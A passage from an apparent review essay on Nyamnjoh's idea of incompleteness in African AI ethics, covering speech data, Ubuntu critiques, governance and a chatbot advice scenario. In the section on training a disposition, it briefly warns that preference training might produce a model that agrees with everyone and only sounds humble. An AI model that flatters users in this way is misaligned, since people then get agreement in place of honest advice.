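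Speech data have also improved. According to Daily Maverick (2025), linguists and computer scientists in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa used a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant to build open datasets that represent how Africans speak, for use in translation, transcription and conversational AI. Suggesting that developers work only from text is therefore too strong. However, in *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) report interviews in which a Kenyan content moderation specialist complains that no chatbot answers in Swahili and that the accent is not African. The first complaint seems to conflict with the existence of UlizaLlama, a health app for Swahili-speaking women that Primus and Lamoureaux mention themselves. The complaint about accents fits their argument better. But neither the new datasets nor the interview measures how a 2026 model handles Sesotho tone, and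 the technical part of their argument is most plausible for voice systems.

### Incompleteness as a stance towards data

Primus and Lamoureaux bring in Nyamnjoh in a single sentence near the end, writing that incompleteness can be an ethical stance, in contrast to "striving for totalizing linguistic capture". They seem to mean that a developer who believes a dataset could contain a whole language will treat the written standard as the language and everything else as noise, while accepting that no dataset will ever be complete gives developers a reason to keep going back to the speakers.

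Unlike de Vries and Thiel, they also give developers specific advice. They ask developers to go beyond text and include tonal speech, gesture, storytelling, music and information about cultural setting, and they want native speakers to annotate cultural meanings as well as grammatical categories. They also argue that African communities should define ethical commitments from the way those communities use language, and should not have to import ready-made standards of fairness, explainability and trust from Euro-American computer science. Most of this advice would make sense to someone who had never heard of Nyamnjoh. For example, a speech engineer could ask for tonal recordings because the product sounds wrong without them.

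The advice is also in tension with the stance. If the fault lies in trying to capture everything, then recording people's gestures, stories and music as well as their words looks like a more ambitious attempt to do so. It would give the company building the model more information about the grandmother than text did. Primus and Lamoureaux could reply that it depends on who is in control, since they want AI that stays accountable to the communities whose languages it uses. That is a good reply, but it relies on a principle about consent and control that incompleteness does not supply. A community might reasonably decide to keep some forms of speech out of the dataset, and the post would be stronger if it explicitly gave speakers that option.

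Some people who share their politics think recording too little is the greater danger. In Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026), a fellow named Kaneunyenye warns that the continent faces linguistic extinction without AI models that accurately speak and translate languages such as Chichewa and Lingala. Because many African languages survive through oral tradition, he sees turning them into data as a way of preserving the people who passed them on. Chichewa and Lingala have millions of speakers each, so extinction is an odd fear for them, but it is a serious one for small languages with few young speakers. For those languages, an imperfect archive may be much better than refusing on principle to record them.

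Primus and Lamoureaux cite Metz's 2012 paper on moral status alongside Nyamnjoh, in support of valuing "relationality over representation". Metz's paper is less closely related than the citation suggests, because he ties moral status to a capacity for relationships, and a child whose language a chatbot mangles keeps that capacity and so the same status. The post's claim that taking part in social and communicative networks makes people who they are is closer to Mhlambi's view. Metz and Nyamnjoh contribute general support for valuing relationships here, but the argument about Sesotho would hold without either of them.

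### Endless upgrades and final answers

Benson O. Igboin, a scholar of religion in Nigeria and South Africa, draws directly on Nyamnjoh's published Frankfurt lectures to criticise transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits through technology. Igboin's *The illusion of limitlessness* (2025) responds to the South African theologian Cornel du Toit in the journal Verbum et Ecclesia.

Igboin equates enhancing human powers with mobility, and needing further enhancement with incompleteness. Someone who upgrades their body or mind gains new abilities but then needs another upgrade, and another after that. Machines are also limited if they depend on people to improve them, and even if they could improve themselves, needing improvement would show that they were finite. Transhumanists who promise an escape from limits are therefore promising an illusion. The argument makes good use of Nyamnjoh's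 point that every extension of a person's powers brings a new dependence, and it shows what is wrong with the word "limitless".

Igboin then concludes that it is also an illusion to think machines will be superior to human beings. This does not follow, because something can need constant upgrades and still outperform everyone who upgrades it. Igboin's main example, the humanoid robot Sophia, weakens the argument further, because its conversation was largely scripted and so was a poor guide to the abilities of AI even in 2025. Igboin also says that AI cannot upgrade itself, but this is a claim about engineering, which a theory that everything is unfinished cannot establish.

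The end of Igboin's paper departs furthest from Nyamnjoh. Igboin writes that humans and machines are both incomplete but that only humans know it, and offers this to comfort religious believers who fear that AI will replace them. Even if only humans know it, Igboin is using a shared condition to set humans apart. Nyamnjoh, by contrast, asked people in his juju lecture to stop treating humans and machines as rivals for superiority.

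Igboin also quotes Nyamnjoh on the danger of a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds". The phrase comes from the open letter calling for a pause in AI development that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023, so Nyamnjoh was presumably quoting it. He was aware of the debate, but the warning was not originally his. Igboin says fears of losing control are real but do not justify paralysis, and asks whether it would be ethical to legislate against what the human mind can invent. The article gives no advice to designers.

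The film-maker and academic Agnieszka Piotrowska takes up the idea more briefly in *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy*, an essay published in Times Higher Education in March 2026. Piotrowska had talked with de Vries at the EthicsLab and introduces Nyamnjoh as one of de Vries's collaborators. The essay contrasts incompleteness with the way companies sell AI, as "seamless completion" that delivers optimisation, automation and final answers. This is a fair criticism of the marketing, because a chatbot that answers every question in the same assured tone hides how much it depends on the people who wrote its training data, and how partial those data are.

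Piotrowska adds an idea from psychoanalysis, "techno-transference", to describe how people project desire, fear and authority onto conversational AI. It fits well with incompleteness, because the user who wants a final answer helps to create the illusion of completeness, rather like the princess who wanted a perfect gentleman. The essay ends by asking for AI designed with "solidarity, memory and incompleteness at its core", but Piotrowska does not say what a designer would change.

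### Calls for a plural AI ethics

De Vries, Thiel, Piotrowska, and Primus and Lamoureaux all want African thought to help shape the ethics of technology, and all name Francis Nyamnjoh. Most calls to pluralize AI ethics rely on other thinkers. In a December 2024 essay on AI and peacebuilding, Kujenga Amani, a forum of the Social Science Research Council, proposes a pluriversal ethics based on the work of the Argentine theorist Walter Mignolo. The essay also draws on Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, Achille Mbembe and Frantz Fanon, but does not mention Nyamnjoh.

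The two approaches use the word "incomplete" in opposite ways. In the essay's account of Mignolo, Western thinkers commit a form of colonialism when they dismiss other people's knowledge as incomplete or inferior, and the remedy is to recognise several equally valid worldviews. Nyamnjoh would call all of these worldviews incomplete, including the Western one, and would deny that they were ever separate. He can therefore avoid a problem in the essay, which contrasts a communal Africa with an individualist West and so keeps the kind of division that de Vries wants to abandon. Mignolo's version has a practical advantage, however, because a group that wants to take part in a negotiation usually has to claim a worldview of its own, and describing that worldview as partial and mixed, like everyone else's, weakens its initial position.

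Oguine and colleagues make a similar demand. They interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including five experts from Kenya, Zambia, Ghana and Nigeria, and asked each to define common AI values in their own cultural context. Participants tended to describe privacy as something families and communities hold jointly, transparency as a basis for trust, and fairness as access and representation. A Ghanaian participant complained that content rules ignore local views of nudity, and even local law. The researchers conclude that governance should treat ethical values as open to continuing negotiation.

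The researchers recruited a small sample, partly for convenience, so it cannot show what people in any country think. The paper also attributes a remark about "us" in Māori culture to a participant listed as Bangladeshi. This is presumably a labelling error, but it makes it harder to link views to places. The paper's survey of African philosophy in computing cites Mhlambi and Metz. The idea of ethics as an unfinished negotiation would suit Nyamnjoh, but the researchers drew it from what their participants told them.

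Ideas resembling Nyamnjoh's also appear close to his own academic setting, but it is unclear whether they came from him. In the University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), an account of an EthicsLab webinar, Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa present African feminism as a provocation rather than a finished solution, and resist the expectation that Africa must produce neat alternatives to systems it did not design. The account does not mention incompleteness, though the lab's own work may have influenced the discussion. There is a stronger hint of influence in a publication list from STIAS, a research institute in Stellenbosch. It includes an appraisal of Nyamnjoh's social theory that the Ghanaian philosopher Husein Inusah published in 2023, and Inusah's article from two years later, which draws an "ethics of becoming" for AI from Akan ideas about being. Inusah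 clearly knew Nyamnjoh's work by then, but the Akan have their own philosophy of becoming, so an interest in it need not come from Nyamnjoh.

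## Is the idea too vague to guide AI design or governance? (2023–2026)

Nyamnjoh tells people to acknowledge their debts and keep borrowed power moving, but he doesn't say which debts come first or when a debtor has given back enough. AI developers and regulators have to answer such questions, so they might reasonably find incompleteness too vague to help them. Few people in AI ethics seem to have raised this objection to incompleteness directly, since most who mention the idea have adopted it. Several others have raised it against Ubuntu, and some of their criticisms also apply to incompleteness.

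### Nyamnjoh beside Whitehead

In *A philosophical appraisal of Nyamnjoh's social theory and Whitehead's process ontology*, the Ghanaian philosopher Inusah (2023) compares Nyamnjoh's theory with the work of Alfred North Whitehead, the English mathematician and philosopher who argued in *Process and Reality* (1929) that the world consists of events rather than lasting things. Inusah writes about the decolonisation of knowledge, not AI, but the comparison helps show why Nyamnjoh's idea is vague.

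In Whitehead's system, each event takes in something from earlier events, settles into a definite form, and then becomes material for later ones. A person is a long series of such events. Nyamnjoh also thinks that earlier encounters make people what they are, but he holds that nothing is ever finished, whereas each of Whitehead's events does finish. Both theories describe everything that exists. If a spyware company and a village school are equally incomplete, incompleteness cannot make one better than the other.

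Whitehead's metaphysics includes an account of value, but he left no systematic ethics, so later philosophers have had to develop one. Inusah's bibliography includes one attempt, Brian Henning's *The Ethics of Creativity* (2005), and a 2019 paper by Fore and Hess on using "ethical becoming" to teach engineers about design. A philosophy of becoming can therefore be used to teach design, but only after much further work, which the people who use incompleteness in AI ethics have barely started.

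### Yilma's objections to Ubuntu

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, makes the most thorough case against Ubuntu as a guide to AI. Yilma complains that descriptions of what Ubuntu requires are generic. For example, one group of scholars lists solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus. A 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights names a "communitarian ethos" alongside Ubuntu, even though Ubuntu is itself communitarian. The resolution also lists freedom from domination and discrimination, which human rights law protects everywhere.

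Yilma accepts that engineers can build values into technology. Value-sensitive design, for example, starts from explicit values and translates them into technical choices. But the method needs values with clear content, and Yilma doubts that a developer could work out what to build from the saying that a person is a person through others.

This objection applies almost unchanged to incompleteness. Nobody can make a chatbot more incomplete, because on Nyamnjoh's view it is already incomplete. A developer could design it to disclose more about its limits, but ordinary honesty already requires that.

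"Fairness" was no clearer than incompleteness when computer scientists took it up. They made it usable by proposing measures, such as equal error rates for different groups, and then found that some of the measures conflict, so somebody still has to choose between them. Starting out vague is not enough reason to reject an idea. A better criticism of incompleteness is that the people using it have not yet proposed anything an engineer could measure or a colleague could show to be wrong.

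Yilma also objects that the meaning of Ubuntu keeps changing. Writers have variously treated it as an ideology, a worldview, a doctrine or an ethic, and the familiar saying became its popular description only in the early 1990s. Incompleteness has an advantage because it comes from one living author whom readers can consult. That advantage may not last, since Wellcome's summary already reduces conviviality to kindness.

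Yilma doubts whether Ubuntu represents 55 diverse countries. South Africa's interim constitution mentioned Ubuntu but the current one does not, and Metz's definition of African ethics leaves out the Arab north. Most of these doubts do not apply to incompleteness, because Nyamnjoh does not present it as an ethic that all Africans share. The publisher of Nyamnjoh's 2024 book claims "universal application" for the book's ideas. That claim would count against incompleteness under Yilma's definition, which reserves the label "African ethical perspectives" for values unique to communities on the continent.

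Yilma's definition is hard to combine with the demand for clear, practicable principles, because the more precisely anyone spells out a rule about consent or appeals, the more likely Brazil or Norway already has one. A regulator should care much more about whether the rule works than about whether another country already has it.

Finally, Yilma finds no mention of Ubuntu in the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the only African countries that had published one in English. Benin comes closest by asking monitors to consider "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity, among other things. Egypt's charter for responsible AI lists five principles common in Western guidelines, and Mauritius used policies from mainly OECD countries as its benchmark.

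Yilma takes the omissions as further evidence against Ubuntu, but they may have more to do with who wrote the documents. Smart Africa, which co-wrote Ghana's strategy, had already produced a continental blueprint that does not address AI ethics. The survey is even weaker evidence about incompleteness, because all five countries finished their strategies before de Vries published her article in 2024.

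### Adding an idea without changing the analysis

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the EthicsLab and a different scholar from Francis B. Nyamnjoh, is more sympathetic to Ubuntu but dislikes how people use it. In the post republished by the University of Cape Town, he says papers often set out a problem such as bias or data colonialism, introduce Ubuntu as a counterpoint, praise care and solidarity, and stop there. He asks whether Ubuntu leads to different reasoning, obligations or institutions, or only signals that the writer respects African culture.

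Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh gives some credit to Mensah and van Wynsberghe's 2025 work on Ubuntu and sustainable AI. They point out that mines and electronic waste sites often displace or harm women who farm and care for families in rural areas. They also treat environmental damage as a breach in a moral order that includes ancestors and future generations, and they criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu itself. This changes who counts as injured and what others owe them. But he finds that they give little detail on the mechanisms and policy tools that would follow from their environmental argument.

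Incompleteness has a mixed record by his standard. It adds little to Primus and Lamoureaux's design advice. It changes the analysis more in the juju essay, where the image of the hidden drummer shifts attention from a device's behaviour to the people who control it.

Identifying who holds power over AI does not redistribute that power. In Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke describe eight ways of framing AI on the continent, including economic leapfrogging and state sovereignty. The eight include Ubuntu but not incompleteness. They warn that Ubuntu at its weakest "pluralises AI ethics without redistributing authority over infrastructure, capital, or standards".

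Incompleteness is more open to this criticism than Ubuntu because it treats dependence as normal. Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Timcke note that African governments can declare sovereignty over AI while relying on foreign cloud services and imported models. Francis Nyamnjoh could fairly say that no country is self-sufficient in AI, but a cloud company could make the same argument to a government that wants to move its data elsewhere.

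A government needs to distinguish between dependence it can end and dependence it can't. Nyamnjoh's objection to monopolising borrowed power suggests a distinction like this, but a procurement officer would have to write it into a contract, for instance as a right to export the data and change supplier at a known cost.

### What happens when Ubuntu becomes a set of principles

Odero, Nderitu and Samuel (2024), in *The Ubuntu Way*, try to supply the detail Yilma finds missing. They derive four principles for AI in health research. One, communalism, ties each person's well-being to that of the community and calls for openness towards the community. Under the other three, researchers should support communities so that nobody misses out on health services, put the needs of the most vulnerable first, and involve the community in decisions. They attach familiar requirements to each principle, such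 as transparency, accountability and sustainability, and want researchers to consider the effects on individuals, communities, nations and the environment.

Some of this is definite enough to use, because researchers can tell whether they have followed it even if they disagree with it. One rule is that researchers should go ahead only if the infrastructure exists to distribute the resulting technology equitably. An ethics committee reviewing a tool that reads chest X-rays could therefore ask whether the clinics that supplied the images will be able to run it, and refuse approval if they won't. Another rule is that consent may require the agreement of the community and its local gatekeepers as well as the individual.

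De Vries would say that translating Ubuntu into the four principles hides disagreements among philosophers of Ubuntu. Odero and colleagues know her objections and share her worry that uncritical use makes Ubuntu look absolute. Yet they connect communalism with "the greatest good for the greatest number", which is close to the maximizing approach that Metz uses African values to reject.

The rule about gatekeepers also has a drawback of the kind that feminist critics of Ubuntu fear. If a woman wants to join a study, the gatekeeper may be the person she least wants to ask. Community approval could protect her from exploitation by researchers but still leave her under pressure at home.

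Odero and colleagues admit that they cannot say whether "the community" is local, national or international. Historically, they write, Ubuntu was a local idea, and people often regarded members of other ethnic groups as less human. This is a serious problem for AI research because a company may train a model on records from several districts and sell it in another country.

Incompleteness helps a little here. In *We Can Re-invent Ourselves and Our Future*, a review of Nyamnjoh's 2024 book, Osha observes that much of Nyamnjoh's earlier research examined how the search for belonging can include a compulsion to ostracise others. A committee that took this seriously would be suspicious of anyone claiming to speak for a closed and unanimous group. It would still need to decide whose approval to seek, and whether one village's refusal should stop a study in ten others.

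Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* goes further still by announcing an "Ubuntu AI Scorecard" as well as an "Ubuntu AI Framework". Both grew out of a meeting of researchers, artists, technologists and civil society groups, and both start from the fact that most AI systems used in Africa come from elsewhere. A ministry could use a good scorecard to compare two foreign suppliers. But the suppliers would soon learn to write whatever earns points, and de Vries's fear that a formula stops people from thinking would then be quite realistic.

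### A disposition instead of a procedure

Admirers of Nyamnjoh can reply that these critics are wrong to expect a formula from him. Conviviality is a disposition, like patience or courage, and people don't reject patience for lacking a formula. In his lecture to psychologists, Nyamnjoh recommends a convivial approach to healing. Such an approach can improve how a healer listens to a patient without specifying a treatment. Virtue ethicists argue more generally that rules can't cover every case and that good judgement has to take over where they end.

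This is a good answer for researchers and others who can judge case by case. It doesn't work for an official who has to write a rule, because the state cannot fine a company for lacking curiosity. The official could require what a humble company would do anyway, such as retesting a system every year, publishing its data sources and giving people a way to appeal. But the official would have to get the retesting interval, the level of detail and the deadline for appeals from another source.

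Nyamnjoh's advice can also support opposite rules. If a community records its speech for an AI dataset, an open licence keeps the recordings in circulation, as he recommends, but it also lets a rich foreign company build a product from them and give nothing back. A restrictive licence protects the community's claim but keeps some of the knowledge from circulating. Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh mentions proposals for a data commons, in which people govern data cooperatively as a shared resource. That may well be the best compromise, but its members would have to decide whom to admit and what to charge.

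A disposition is more useful to someone training a model. Developers already give chatbots traits such as warmth by having people or other models compare pairs of answers and rewarding the preferred kind. In principle they could reward conviviality the same way, if the raters could recognise it. But they might reward answers that only sound convivial. Gemini readily agreed with Nyamnjoh that AI should be humble, and a model that learned to agree with everyone would sound humble without being curious about anything. To avoid this, developers would need examples in which the convivial answer contradicts the user.

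### An illustration: a promotion far from Harare

A 2026 essay in the magazine *Aeon* describes a woman in Harare who asks a chatbot whether to take a promotion far from her community. Suppose the new job is in Johannesburg, and she pays her younger brother's school fees and takes her mother to a clinic every month.

If people are incomplete in Nyamnjoh's sense, the chatbot should not tell her that her career is hers alone, since other people helped make it possible and some now rely on her. It also should not assume that loyalty means staying. Nyamnjoh thinks people grow through mobility, and with a higher salary and a phone she might do more for her brother from Johannesburg than she can from Harare.

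A developer who tries to make a chatbot sound African risks making the second mistake. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a study of bias in large language models, reports that models expressed African characters' personhood mainly through family sacrifice and communal obligation. It uses Mhlambi's framework to argue that this misrepresents Ubuntu. A chatbot that inferred the woman's values from her location could repeat the stereotype as advice and make her feel guilty for wanting the job.

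A convivial chatbot would probably begin by asking who could take her mother to the clinic, whether the employer would let her work from Harare for part of the month, and what she herself wants. It would also say that it has heard only her side. This is sensible and better than a generic list of pros and cons, but a good careers adviser who had never read Nyamnjoh would do the same.

Once she has answered the questions, she still does not know what to do. Her brother would gain money and her mother would lose a companion, and incompleteness gives her no way to weigh one against the other. Nyamnjoh's remark that borrowed things need not return to the lender, so long as they circulate, adds to the problem. Taken literally, it would let her return her mother's years of care by helping strangers in Johannesburg. Most people would think that her mother has a stronger claim than strangers do. Metz's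 emphasis on harmonious relationships would explain why, but she could not use it to decide whether monthly visits were enough.

A developer therefore has to decide whether the chatbot should ever recommend an answer. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which examines how language models judge such conflicts, cautions against pushing models towards a single answer because this could suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture. That supports leaving the decision to her. But the study used invented scenarios and English prompts, so it doesn't show what people in Harare would find helpful. Someone who has asked twice for an opinion may find a third round of questions evasive.

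The developer must also decide whether to test the product in Shona, whom to employ as raters, and how long to store what the woman has disclosed about her mother's health. Her mother has not agreed to the disclosure or the storage. On the South African news site ITWeb, Naidoo adds that machines can mimic empathy but "carry no obligation". If the move goes badly, the woman's aunt may have to live with the advice she gave, but the chatbot will not. A developer could reasonably respond by having the chatbot suggest that the woman talk to her aunt before deciding.

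A regulator would have good reason to find out who runs the chatbot, though little right to dictate which job it recommends to her. If a recruitment firm earns a fee when she accepts the post, the chatbot's friendly questions are part of a sale. An investigator guided by Nyamnjoh's image of the drummer in the bush would look for that fee. The regulator would then have to choose between requiring the firm to disclose the fee and banning such payments.
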